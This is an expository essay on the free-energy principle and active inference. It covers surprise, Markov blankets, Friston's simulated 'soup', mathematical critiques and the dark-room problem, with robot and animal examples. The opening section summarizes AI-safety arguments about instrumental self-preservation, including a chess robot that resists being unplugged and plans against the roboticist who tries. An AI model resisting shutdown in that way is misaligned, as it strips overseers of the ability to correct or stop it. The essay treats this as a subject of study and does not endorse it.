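# Free-energy minimization, self-evidencing and the dark-room problem for artificial agents

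## Surprise, free energy and what an agent expects

The free-energy principle is a mathematical account of how living things, and perhaps machines, persist over time. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced it about twenty years ago to describe the brain, and he and others have since extended it to any system that keeps its form in a changing environment. According to the principle, such a system behaves as if it were avoiding surprise, meaning observations that are improbable for a system of its kind. A fish spends nearly all its life in water, so finding itself on land would be surprising in this sense. Active inference is the theory of perception and action that grew out of the principle, and some engineers now propose to build robots with it. The standard objection, called the dark-room problem, is that an agent that only minimizes surprise should look for the most predictable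 place available and stay there, whatever happens to it.

The objection raises the question of whether an agent that minimizes surprise preserves itself by definition, as a means to its other goals, or only if its designer arranges it. Writers on AI safety usually argue that self-preservation is a means. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess once it is turned off. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that an agent can pursue only while it is running, so self-preservation is useful to agents with very different goals.

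In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot then plans against a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because its utility function counts only chess and assigns no penalty to murder. This instrumental route to self-preservation is also the main worry in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which adds that people might give a machine that goal on purpose, some because they would be happy to see it replace humanity and others because they want a more human-like entity to interact with.

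Friston's school comes closer to saying that self-preservation holds by definition. *Predictions not commands*, an account of motor control that starts from the free-energy principle, states that systems that minimize their sensory surprise thereby maximize their chance of staying within physiological bounds "(by definition)". Some work also tries to combine this view with the instrumental one. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) classes self-preservation as an instrumental goal and redescribes it as a mixture of curiosity and empowerment, which is an agent's reliable control over what happens next. The paper concedes that nobody has a complete list of instrumental goals to check. A theory may also describe a behaviour without predicting that any given agent will show it.

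### The basic terms

**Surprise** is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an observation, −ln p(o), measured in nats. A certain event has a surprise of 0 nats, heads on a fair coin has 0.69, and rain in a desert town where it rains one day in a hundred has 4.6. The figure doesn't depend on how the townspeople react to the rain. In *The free energy principle for action and perception*, Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) remark that the word has caused much confusion for this reason, and they use "surprisal" instead.

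**Entropy** is average surprise. The weather in the desert town has an entropy of about 0.06 nats because it is nearly always the same, while a town where rain and sun are equally likely has 0.69. Living bodies resemble the desert town. Their characteristic states are the ones a system of their kind usually occupies while it exists, such as a temperature near 37 degrees for a healthy person. An organism revisits a small number of these states with high probability, so their distribution has low entropy. *Answering Schrödinger's question* therefore treats the long-term requirement of survival as a moment-to-moment requirement to avoid surprise. The claim that everything that persists must behave this way is a separate one and depends on further conditions.

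An agent's probabilities come from its **generative model**, which describes how hidden causes, the agent's own actions and its observations are probabilistically related. Friston's *The Physics of ‘As If’* gives the minimal version: a probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. One can always split this distribution into a prior (how likely each cause is beforehand) and a likelihood (how likely each observation is, given the cause). Someone who smells smoke in the kitchen relies on such a model to infer whether the cause is burnt toast or a house fire. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an agent that has to infer the hidden temperature of a nearby heat source from the warmth its temperature receptors detect.

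**Free energy**, short for variational free energy, is a quantity that an agent can compute and that is never less than the agent's surprise. It is like the running total a shopper keeps by rounding every price up to the next pound, which is easy to add up and never less than the bill. It is different from the free energy of thermodynamics.

According to **active inference**, perception and action both serve to lower free energy. Lundh (2026) gives an everyday example of each in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of the same name by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston. In perception, an observer looks more closely at what seemed to be an apple, sees that it is a frog, and changes their belief. In action, someone opens a window to cool a room that is too warm.

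Such a model has to contain more than forecasts. A person opens the window because the room is no longer at the temperature they count on. Active inference represents this kind of target as **prior preferences**, a probability distribution over outcomes that the agent treats as what it expects to bring about. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias, because the model assigns higher probability to preferred sensations, which makes courses of action that lead to them more plausible. A commuter who assumes she will be home by seven, and walks when the bus doesn't come, acts in roughly this way.

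Lundh objects that prescriptions do not reduce to descriptions, and he doubts that bacteria have beliefs about what is likely. His doubt about bacteria hardly applies to machines, because a programmer can write down a distribution without supposing that the machine believes anything in the ordinary sense. His other objection does apply, because active inference uses the same kind of mathematical object to represent forecasts and goals, even though only forecasts should be revised when the evidence goes against them.

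**Viability limits** are the bounds on variables such as energy or temperature beyond which the agent stops functioning. A phone shuts down when its battery is empty, even if its owner expected it to last longer. Prior preferences are part of the agent's model, while viability limits depend on its body and surroundings, so the two may not match. Buckley and colleagues note that the theory implicitly assumes an organism's built-in expectations favour its survival, and they suggest that evolution may have produced such expectations. A robot has no evolutionary history that could have given it these expectations.

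### The formula and a shiver

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives free energy in a form that separates its two parts. With s for the hidden state and o for the observation,

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here q(s) is the agent's current belief about the hidden state, and p(s|o) is the posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would yield from the agent's own model after the observation. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent's belief is from the posterior. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The second term is the surprise of the observation, which does not depend on q.

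Suppose an agent cannot read its own temperature but notices whether it is shivering. Its model gives a prior probability of 0.1 to being cold. Shivering has probability 0.8 if the agent is cold and 0.05 if it is warm. The probability of shivering is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125, or one in eight, and the surprise of a shiver is ln 8 = 2.08 nats. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of being cold is 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64.

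Now the agent shivers. Until it updates, it still assigns probability 0.9 to being warm. The table gives its free energy for that belief, for the exact posterior, and for beliefs that result from updating too little or too much.

| Believed probability of being cold | Divergence from the posterior (nats) | Surprise (nats) | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no update yet) | 0.64 | 2.08 | 2.72 |
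| 0.40 | 0.12 | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| 0.64 (exact posterior) | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 2.08 | 2.26 |

The agent can lower F from 2.72 to 2.08 by updating its belief. Perception can't lower it further, because the belief then matches the model's exact posterior and the remaining F is the surprise of the shiver itself. The agent then has to act to change what it observes. If it puts on a coat and stops shivering, the next observation has a surprise of −ln 0.875 = 0.13 nats under the same model. An agent that plans ahead needs a score for observations it has not yet made, called expected free energy. How strongly it tries to correct a discrepancy depends on precision, the weight it gives to a prediction or a sensory signal.

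With two hidden states, an agent can compute surprise directly by adding two products and taking a logarithm, but this soon becomes impractical in larger models. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) gives the example of a model with 80 parameters, each with ten possible values, where computing the probability of the data requires a sum of 10^80 terms. Free energy avoids this sum because it can be written as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the current belief from the prior, and accuracy is the average of ln p(o|s) under the current belief. For the agent that has not yet updated, complexity is zero and accuracy is 0.1 × ln 0.8 + 0.9 × ln 0.05 = −2.72, which gives the table's value of 2.72 without using p(o). The agent can then adjust its belief in whatever direction lowers F.

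In practice, engineers restrict an agent's beliefs to a manageable family, such as bell curves, so F usually stays somewhat above the surprise. De Vries regards this gap as a real penalty of inference that a robot with limited time and power should take into account. A cruder model whose inference takes little computation may serve such a robot better than an excellent model it cannot use in time.

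Statisticians call p(o) the evidence for a model. Lowering surprise raises that evidence, so an agent is called self-evidencing when it acts and perceives in ways that make its observations raise the evidence for the model it embodies. An agent that puts on a coat, for example, gathers a little evidence that it is the sort of thing that is usually warm.

### A description, a theory of brains and a programmed objective

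People use the phrase "minimizes free energy" to make claims of very different status about a system, and much of the dispute about self-preservation comes from switching between these claims.

In its most general sense, "free-energy minimization" describes systems that already persist. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask "if things exist, what must they do?", whereas biologists often ask what things must do in order to exist. They call the principle almost tautological and compare it with the principle of least action in mechanics, which is no guide to throwing a ball. Nothing inside the system has to calculate F. Its dynamics only need a mathematical form that an observer can read as inference, which is what Friston means by "as if". He compares this to an astronomer treating the moon as a sphere, which involves no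 approximation when only the moon's path matters.

The claim that self-preservation holds by definition belongs to this descriptive sense, and it is weaker than it seems. The reasoning is that a system that persists must have low surprise, which does not guarantee that a particular machine will persist. An agent that starves does not refute the principle, because it is no longer one of the systems the principle describes. The description may not fit even systems that do persist, because the mathematics requires strict conditions. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) leaves open whether real organisms, and especially brains, meet those conditions. If they do not, the principle could be mathematically sound but useless for explaining what it was meant to explain.

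A bolder claim is that neurons carry out something like the calculation in the table. Da Costa and colleagues call this a process theory, a hypothesis about the computations and biology that might implement active inference. Experiments can count against it. Its most common form is predictive coding, in which higher levels of the brain send predictions down, lower levels send errors back, and brain states shift until the errors are small.

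The blog post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* objects to sentences that move from description to theory without marking the change, such as "In order to minimize free energy, the agent learns an internal model". The agent may or may not learn one. Hamiltonian mechanics applies to stars, but nobody would claim that this is why stars burn hydrogen. The objection is sound and compatible with Friston's own view that no experiment can falsify the principle. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) adds a practical difficulty. When a prediction about the brain fails, the error may be in the assumption that the brain is Bayesian, in the particular approximation, or in the probabilistic model, and a useful test has to distinguish between these.

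With a programmed agent, there is no uncertainty about mechanism, because an engineer has written F into the code and a computer lowers it. De Vries recommends this approach for robots, with perception, learning, planning and control all under one objective, but his case is theoretical and includes no benchmark comparisons. He also notes that treating internal states as beliefs about the world is an interpretation in a natural system but a design decision in a synthetic agent, where the engineer also chooses the rest of the generative model, including the prior preferences.

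Whether an agent preserves itself therefore depends on what the engineer wrote into its model. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the "survival instinct" of active-inference agents as set points within the preference distribution. Departing from a set point raises free energy, and the agent acts to return to it. The shivering agent has a crude preference of this kind, since its model assigns shivering a probability of only 0.125. Suppose the engineer raises the prior probability of being cold from 0.1 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. Shivering now has a probability of 0.725 and a surprise of 0.32 nats, while not shivering has a surprise of 1.29 nats. An agent with this model lowers its surprise by taking its coat off, and it will keep minimizing free energy correctly until the cold pushes it past its viability limits.

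## A simulated soup and the claim that whatever persists minimizes surprise

The shivering agent does whatever its engineer's model makes likely. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) instead simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 simple particles that nobody had programmed with a model or a goal. He picked out a cluster with an inside and an outside, and argued that it appears to infer the state of its surroundings and act to keep itself intact. He offered the simulation as a proof of principle for the more general claim that almost any system that lasts and has a boundary will appear to do the same.

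### What happens in the soup

Each particle has a position, a velocity and three numbers that describe its chemical or electrical state. These three numbers follow the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic change, and they change faster in some particles than in others. Particles influence each other's chemistry only when they are within one unit of distance. At close range they repel each other strongly, while a weaker force pulls them together if their chemical states match. Friction slows them, random noise jostles them, and a pull towards the centre stops them from drifting apart. Friston also made a randomly chosen third of the particles "closed", so their chemistry could no longer affect their neighbours.

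With some settings the soup behaves like a gas or a crystal, and with others collisions keep throwing particles outwards and the motion never settles. With most settings, the soup forms a clump after about 1,000 simulated seconds, and its particles keep moving. Friston analysed one such run, which lasted 2,048 seconds.

He then needed a boundary, and used a **Markov blanket**, a set of states that statistically separates an inside from an outside, so that anyone who knows the blanket's states learns nothing more about either by looking at the other. For example, a guard in a windowless booth sees a car park only on a screen and affects it only by raising a barrier. At first sight, the screen and the barrier form a blanket between the guard and the cars. The screen corresponds to what Friston calls sensory states, which the outside influences, and the barrier to active states, which the outside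 does not influence. In a cell, he treats the surface of the membrane as sensory and the filaments beneath it as active. A candle flame has no blanket in his view, because the flow of gas destroys any arrangement of its molecules almost at once.

To find the soup's blanket, Friston recorded which particles had come close enough to influence which others at least once in the last 256 seconds. He then calculated how strongly each particle belonged to the most densely connected group and took the top eight as the inside. The blanket consisted of every other particle that influenced one of the eight, responded to one of the eight, or acted on a particle that one of the eight also acted on. It contained 38 particles, and 82 remained outside. The inner eight formed a small loop, with active particles around them and sensory particles further out. All the closed particles had ended up at the edge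 of the soup.

Friston chose the number eight, and he accepts that a system can have many blankets. An animal has one, and so does each of its organs and cells. The simulation therefore can't show which of these nested things is the one that persists.

Next he tested whether the inside carried information about the outside. He reduced the chemical activity of the eight inner particles over the last 512 seconds to 32 patterns, and looked for the combination of patterns that best matched the movement of each outer particle. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the outer movements reversed in time, which destroys any real relation between the two. Five of the 82 outer particles gave a better match than any in the control. Friston puts the probability of this by chance at 0.00052. The binomial formula gives that figure for six or more such matches, and about 0.0034 for five or more, which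 is still small. Both figures treat the outer particles as independent, although neighbouring particles push each other.

The best match was with the particle furthest from the inner eight, and the inner activity seemed to change before a large swing in that particle's position. Friston writes that internal states can predict external ones, but this is a correlation, since the patterns used inner activity from before each moment and up to 16 seconds after it. He compares the result to Huygens's pendulum clocks, which synchronized through tiny movements of the beams they hung from. He also asks whether the inner particles register the outer movements or cause them, but the correlation doesn't show which.

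Finally, he damaged the cluster by disabling one kind of particle at a time, so that it could still move and respond but no longer affected its neighbours' chemistry. He then followed the cluster for another 512 seconds. An undamaged cluster kept an almost crystalline arrangement. When he disabled the active particles, they quickly left the interior, and the sensory particles moved in and disrupted the inner eight. When he disabled the sensory particles, they drifted outwards. Disabling the inner eight did the most harm, because they migrated out through the blanket and beyond it.

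Friston takes this as evidence of autopoiesis, or self-creation, because the cluster's structure depends on its activity. The force law explains much of the effect. Particles attract each other only when their chemistry is synchronized, and Friston suggests that a closed particle can't establish a synchronized exchange with the others. None of the equations contains free energy, a model of the surroundings or a term for the cluster's survival. Friston also didn't test whether a damaged cluster could regain its shape.

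### The argument in five steps

An older version of the argument was that systems that do not minimize free energy can't last, so living systems must minimize it. Friston found this somewhat tautological, and a 2012 dialogue about the dark room raised the same objection. He reversed the argument into a descriptive claim that whatever exists minimizes free energy. His reasoning has five steps, and each depends on an assumption.

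1. *A persisting system keeps returning to its characteristic states.* This assumes a steady state, in which the probability of finding the system in any given state stays the same over the period in question, even though the system itself moves about. It also assumes that the blanket lasts, because otherwise there is no single system to do the returning.

2. *Its distribution over states therefore has low entropy.* This assumes that the characteristic states are few compared with the states the system could occupy. A steady state doesn't guarantee that. Gas in a sealed box reaches a steady state too, and it does so by spreading out as far as it can.

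3. *Entropy is the long-run average of surprise.* This assumes **ergodicity**, which means that averages over time for one system equal averages over the whole distribution of states. Suppose one robot always works in bay A and another always works in bay B. Across the pair, each bay has a probability of one half and the average surprise is 0.69 nats, yet a robot judged by its own record has a surprise of zero. The two averages differ because neither robot ever visits the other's bay.

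4. *Low surprise is high evidence for a model.* As algebra this needs no assumption, since surprise and log evidence differ only in sign. The assumption is that the system has a model in the first place. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, supply one by treating the steady-state distribution over external and blanket states as the generative model. The system doesn't have to store it anywhere.

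5. *So the system gathers evidence for its own existence.* This is self-evidencing, a term that Friston and his co-authors take from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's 2016 article *The Self-Evidencing Brain*. Hohwy wrote about brains, whereas they extend the idea to anything that exists. The step assumes that the system's inner states encode beliefs about the outside, and that a description of its average motion also describes what it does.

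### A marble in a shaken bowl

The first four steps can hold for something that does nothing for its own sake. Suppose a marble lies in a bowl of oil that someone keeps shaking. When it is x centimetres from the middle, it rolls back at x centimetres per second, and the shaking gives its position a normal distribution with a variance of one square centimetre. The surprise of finding it at x is then x²/2 plus a constant, so the marble's speed always numerically equals the slope of the surprise. At two centimetres from the middle, for example, the surprise is 2 nats higher than at the middle and rises by 2 nats per centimetre, and the marble rolls back at two centimetres per second.

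This is the core of Friston's mathematics in one dimension. With more dimensions, motion at steady state also has a circulating part that leaves surprise unchanged. Friston compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path, where height stands for probability. But to work out the marble's distribution, an observer has to know how the marble moves or watch it for a long time. Saying that it moves towards low surprise then adds nothing to what the observer already knew.

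Acting *in order to* persist is a stronger property, because it implies that the system would behave differently if its usual behaviour stopped keeping it in existence. The marble lacks this property, since it would still roll to the middle of the bowl and drop out if someone drilled a hole there.

The lesions in the soup don't test for this property, because they removed an influence that held the cluster together, and the cluster fell apart. A test of purpose would change what the cluster needs to stay intact and then check whether the particles' behaviour changed to suit. Friston claims only an appearance of purpose, and he describes the resulting homoeostasis, the maintenance of stable internal conditions, "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests". He also notes that a petrified stone has low entropy, but says living systems differ from it because they move around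 widely while revisiting a limited number of states, a description that also fits the marble.

### Objections from the mathematics

Another problem with the fifth step is that the 2013 proof behind it contains errors. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, checked the proof step by step and found that papers on the principle define a Markov blanket in two ways. One definition requires the inside and the outside to affect each other only through the blanket. The other requires that someone who knows the blanket's current state learns nothing more about the outside by also looking at the inside.

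Neither definition implies the other. Suppose the guard saw a lorry drive in ten minutes ago and park out of the camera's view. Every influence between him and the car park passes through the screen and the barrier, yet his memory contains information about the car park that the screen no longer shows. Biehl and his co-authors show the same thing with a linear system of four variables, in which the outside and the inside have no direct influence on each other and every permitted influence has a strength of −2/3. If the blanket worked in the informational sense, one entry in the system's matrix of statistical dependencies would be zero, but it is −12/85.

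This matters for the soup because Friston found its blanket from a list of influences. As Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues explain in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), his rule for picking out the 38 particles is reliable in networks without loops but can fail in networks with them, and the soup has many. Friston, Da Costa and Parr concede in a footnote to their reply to Biehl that the usual rule doesn't carry over directly to coupled motion of this kind. Friston did not check whether the inner and outer particles were independent given the 38 between them, so the soup may have a blanket defined by influences but not one defined by conditional independence.

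Biehl's group also disputes the claim that the inner states come to encode the correct beliefs. In his proof, Friston argues that the divergence between the encoded belief and the posterior has zero slope, so it must be at its minimum, and the two distributions must therefore be equal. But if the slope is zero everywhere, the divergence is only constant, and that constant can have any value. The group constructs examples in which the divergence is arbitrarily large, and others in which no suitable encoding exists.

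In their reply, Friston and colleagues accept some of these observations but maintain that none of them defeats the principle. They restrict it to systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket, and admit that the early papers did not make this explicit. They argue that the size of the gap doesn't matter as long as it is roughly the same everywhere, because adding a constant to free energy doesn't change the direction in which it decreases. They also say that nothing guarantees a constant gap. They conclude that the principle means an observer can always read self-organizing systems as approximating approximate Bayesian inference, not that these systems minimize variational free energy.

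The reply also changes what encodes the beliefs, from the inner state at a given moment to the average inner state for a given state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues point out that in versions of this kind, the quantity that encodes beliefs depends only on the blanket, so it can't contain more information about the outside than the blanket does. It then becomes unclear why anyone should attribute the beliefs to the inside. The restricted principle may be consistent, but anyone using it must now examine how a thing is connected to its surroundings before concluding from its existence that its inner states encode beliefs about them.

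Aguilera and colleagues studied how often suitable connections occur in weakly connected linear systems with random noise, the simplest kind for which they could calculate the answer exactly. The required conditions held only in a very narrow range of cases. One condition was symmetry, meaning that the agent affects its surroundings in the same way as the surroundings affect the agent. Living things rarely have this symmetry. Cells, for instance, depend on differences between the inside and the outside of their membranes.

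The other objection from Aguilera's group is that the free-energy argument wrongly uses the average motion for a given blanket state to describe how the system's expected state changes. By analogy, on a road where as many cars go east as west, the average velocity of the cars passing a given lamp post is zero, although every car is moving. To predict where one car will be next, an observer has to know where it was a moment ago, and the average doesn't include that information. When the group imposes the required symmetry on a weakly connected system, the average motion vanishes to first order, while the most likely external state goes on changing. In another example, a system with two variables spirals in towards a resting point while the average points away from it. For weakly connected systems, using the average this way works only when there is no noise and the agent watches its environment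 without affecting it.

Defenders of the principle have conceded part of this criticism. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, acknowledge that earlier papers described the motion of the most likely state ambiguously, but they argue that the critics misinterpret surprise and free energy, especially their slopes and minima. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts the derivations as largely correct and agrees that a formulation in terms of states does not suit certain simple systems. He conjectures that using paths instead would restore the principle's explanatory power.

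A path formulation assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. For the marble, it gives the probability of a particular roll from the rim to the middle, whereas the older version gives how often the marble is two centimetres out. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston et al., 2023) sets out such a formulation, in which the most probable path is a path of least action, as in classical mechanics. This addresses the problem of the cars, because a trajectory includes where the car has been. It also removes the need for a steady state, since a path can be probable without returning to where it began.

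### Objections from living things

Many biologists and philosophers would object to the steady-state assumption even if the mathematics were flawless, because organisms grow, change and die. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer make this objection in their 2022 paper *Laying down a forking path*. They belong to the enactive school, which holds that an organism makes sense of its world through its history of interactions with it. They argue that the variables describing the organism, and the laws relating those variables, can change over that history. A caterpillar has no wings, so wing position has no characteristic value for it, but a few weeks later the moth's life depends on its wings. Aguilera's group cites this argument in support of its own finding, because an average over many trajectories leaves out the history that enactive theories treat as essential.

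Di Paolo and his co-authors also deny that a Markov blanket is equivalent to the boundary of a living system. In the theory of autopoiesis, a living system produces its own components, and through them the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The soup contains the same 128 particles throughout, so the cluster produces none of its own components. Friston therefore uses "autopoiesis" more loosely than the original theory does, because his cluster only maintains an arrangement of existing parts, as a flock of birds does.

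The philosopher Kathryn Nave makes a related criticism in her 2025 book *A Drive to Survive*. Living matter constantly breaks down, and an organism has to keep rebuilding itself from what it takes in. On her view, it therefore survives through continual change, which a theory of stability describes badly. A robot stays intact when it is switched off, whereas a body starts to fall apart when its metabolism stops. So on this account, even a robot that kept itself perfectly steady would lack the kind of need that gives rise to an organism's drive to survive.

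Friston anticipated some of this in 2013. He wrote that treating organisms as ergodic is a simplification, that real systems are only locally ergodic, and that none lasts indefinitely. The assumption then holds only for a limited period of an organism's life. That is reasonable for a cell over an hour, and his paper is mainly about processes that take seconds to hours. But the assumption gives no way to predict how long that period will last, which an observer needs to know to tell whether a system will survive.

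The path formulation answers the critics better, because the development of an egg into a caterpillar and then a moth can be a highly probable path. It only partly answers Di Paolo and colleagues, since the modeller still has to fix the list of variables beforehand. It also weakens the link with self-preservation, because the typical course of a life, which is the unsurprising one, includes death. Most adult mayflies die within a day or two, so one that was still alive after a month would have followed a much more surprising path than one that died on its second day.

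### A machine that has run for a year

Suppose two warehouse robots have each worked for a year. Each day's work runs their batteries down to 20 per cent at ten in the evening, when both drive to the charger. A timer set for ten o'clock triggers one robot's trip, while the drop to 20 per cent triggers the other's. Their records are identical, so they have the same characteristic states, entropy and average surprise. If the argument shows that one robot has been gathering evidence for its own existence, it shows the same about the other.

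The next day the manager orders a double load, and both batteries reach 20 per cent at six. The robot that monitors its battery goes to the charger. The robot with the timer keeps working until its battery runs out between the shelves at eight. An observer could not have predicted from the year's record which robot would go to the charger.

An observer might still try to predict the next action by assuming that each robot will do whatever is least surprising. The prediction then depends on what the observer has recorded. In a record of charge and location, a robot at 20 per cent charge has always gone to the charger, so the least surprising move is to go now. In a record of time and location, a robot at six o'clock has always been working, so the least surprising move is to keep working. The free-energy principle doesn't determine which record to use. The robots' programs do, and an observer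 who has read them can predict the action without the principle.

We can conclude from the argument only that for a year the machine stayed in the states that count as running, and that it will probably continue to do so if it is in a steady state and its circumstances don't change. The same is true of a machine that survives only because technicians repair it every night. The argument gives no reason to think that either machine would resist being switched off or notice a threat it had never met.

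Friston and colleagues accept that their derivation is by itself only a theoretical exercise. They think it becomes practically interesting when someone writes down a generative model and builds a system that follows the resulting equations. Biehl and colleagues state that their objections don't apply to such agents, because they concern only the attempt to show that free-energy minimizers arise on their own. For an agent built this way, low surprise does help to predict the next action, which might be to drive to the charger or to the quietest corner of the warehouse.

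## The dark room and the reply that surprise depends on the model

A machine that minimizes surprise might well choose the quietest corner of a warehouse, because little unpredictable happens there. Critics of the free-energy principle had long made the same point about animals when Friston debated it with Chris Thornton, who works on information theory, and the philosopher Andy Clark in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012). The paper is written as a conversation between a physicist, a theorist and a philosopher, a format taken from Arthur Eddington's 1920 book on relativity. All three thought there was something importantly right in the idea that living things reduce surprise, but they disagreed about how much it explains.

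### Thornton's dilemma

Thornton starts by noting that nobody can calculate surprise without a model. He imagines arriving at a football match to find all the players running around the edge of the pitch. The running would make sense if he decided he was at an athletics meeting instead. But it was odd only by the standards of football, and he could make sense of it only because he already knew what athletics looks like. The drive to reduce surprise therefore can't explain where models come from, since without a model there is no surprise to reduce.

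One option is to give the agent no real model. It just counts how often each raw signal arrives and uses those frequencies as its probabilities. Such an agent does best by covering its sensors, or by finding the least stimulating place it can, the dark room, and staying there. The other option is to allow the agent any model. It then leaves the room if its model makes darkness improbable and stays if its model makes darkness probable, and either way it reduces its surprise. Thornton concludes that the hypothesis is then true by definition.

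He had put related questions to Friston before. In *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, Friston (2010) answered one about ambiguous sensory evidence by saying that priors resolve the ambiguity. They do, but much of the 2012 debate is about where the agent gets its priors.

### Surprise with and without a model

Friston replies that the objection confuses two quantities. H(s) is the entropy of the sensory signal, which depends only on how often each signal arrives. H(s|m) is average surprise relative to a model m, which also depends on what the agent expects. He describes them in words. If f(s) is the frequency of signal s in some place, and p(s|m) is the probability that the model gives it, they can be written as

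H(s) = −Σ f(s) ln f(s)

H(s|m) = −Σ f(s) ln p(s|m)

The second expression is a cross-entropy. It is H(s) plus the KL divergence of the actual frequencies from the model, so it equals H(s) only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies.

A hypothetical squirrel and cave beetle can each receive three signals: darkness, a still scene and a moving scene. In a sealed dark room, the signal is always darkness. In a meadow, darkness occurs 2 per cent of the time and the other two signals occur 49 per cent of the time each. The squirrel's model gives each signal a probability equal to its frequency in the meadow. The beetle's model gives darkness a probability of 98 per cent and the other signals 1 per cent each.

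| Place | H(s) (nats) | Squirrel's average surprise (nats) | Beetle's average surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| Meadow | 0.78 | 0.78 | 4.51 |

The dark room has the lowest possible H(s), but the squirrel is five times as surprised there as in the meadow, and all of that surprise comes from the mismatch with its model. The beetle should stay where it is. Friston makes the same point with troglophiles, animals that evolved to live in places like caves. He says dark-room agents do exist, but only where some creature can survive in the dark. An animal that expects a rich, stimulating environment will find the room surprising and leave as soon as it can.

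Some of his colleagues think this solves the problem. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues call the problem a "misapprehension" about the meaning of surprise. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) gives the example of a bat, which might expect to spend long periods in a dark room although a human would not.

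The objection has nevertheless kept coming back. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated it in his 2024 book *Living on Earth*, arguing that anyone who really wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room and come out as little as possible. Since that is a biological dead end, he concludes that perception and action must have another purpose. Lundh answers that surprise always depends on a model, and that human models include a preference for light over darkness. He also gives a separate reply based on curiosity, that people who enter a dark room turn on the light because they want to know what is in it.

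Lundh is right that the argument as Godfrey-Smith puts it concerns H(s), but its conclusion is harder to dismiss. In the table, the squirrel leaves the room because its model gives darkness a probability of only 2 per cent, and that number doesn't come from the instruction to minimize surprise. Lundh partly concedes this when he says that what an organism minimizes has to be assessed case by case, and that the theory needs a much more detailed account of generative models.

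### Four camera robots

Thornton used an example about robots to show how strongly surprise depends on the model. Suppose engineers want robots that film football matches from good angles. They build four, MIN1 to MIN4, which all minimize surprise but assign probabilities to pixel colours in different ways. Each then receives an image with a blob of pink in the top right-hand corner.

| Robot | What determines the probabilities | Surprise at the blob | What the robot does |
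|---|---|---|---|
| MIN1 | Light falling on solid objects in view | Intermediate, since pink is possible but unlikely in a stadium | Moves about to sharpen the edge of the blob and crashes into a barrier |
| MIN2 | Statistical properties of the image itself | Very low, since blobs are what its model makes most probable | Nothing |
| MIN3 | Local texture, judged from neighbouring pixels | High, since plain pink has no texture | Wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room |
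| MIN4 | Events in the world as people understand them, including the rules of football | Extremely high, since the blob is a pink elephant in the middle of the pitch | Flees towards somewhere more predictable |

Thornton argues that he could continue the list indefinitely. Until someone specifies how the probabilities are set, "reduce surprise" is compatible with crashing, standing still, wandering off and running away.

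The example also shows a limit of Friston's reply. MIN3 does not seek darkness, and a bare black room would be as bad for it as the pink blob. But it still ends up in a back room in front of a tartan flag, because the tartan is close to the checkerboard pattern that its model makes most probable. The most predictable place under an agent's model need not be dark, but such a place may still exist, and the agent may go there and stop. That is good for the agent only if the place also contains what it needs to keep running. Friston can say that the cave beetle's place does, because beetles that chose badly died out, but MIN3 has not gone through any comparable selection.

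MIN4 is the most instructive of the four for an engineer because it has by far the best model of its surroundings, yet is useless as a camera operator just when the pictures would be worth having. A better model of the world makes the elephant more surprising. To get useful footage, the engineer would have to give MIN4 prior preferences that assign high probability to filming unusual events at close range.

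### Leaving the choice to selection or a designer

Clark thinks Thornton exaggerates the freedom. If only the robots that act in certain ways survive and reproduce, their ways of measuring surprise will come to fit their surroundings. Friston agrees. He says that only one of the possible camera robots has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. He also claims that anyone who specified an environment could use the principle to work out its best inhabitant, because the specification is an implicit model and no other model would have lower free energy.

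This claim is based on a sound result. For a fixed stream of signals, average surprise is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies, as the squirrel's do in the meadow. If all four robots had to predict the same recordings of a season's football, MIN4 would probably have the lowest average surprise, because its model includes the rules. But a robot's movements partly affect which signals it receives. MIN3 receives an almost ideal signal as long as it faces the flag, and MIN2 already had very little surprise. A designer who kept whichever robot had the lowest surprise in actual use could easily choose one of these two and get no film of the match.

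The squirrel and the beetle raise the same difficulty. If each can live where it likes and average surprise is the only score, the beetle in the dark does better, with 0.02 nats against 0.78 for the squirrel in the meadow. Friston's distinction between H(s) and H(s|m) explains why a given squirrel wouldn't prefer the dark room, but a designer who minimizes surprise would still have reason to build beetles instead of squirrels.

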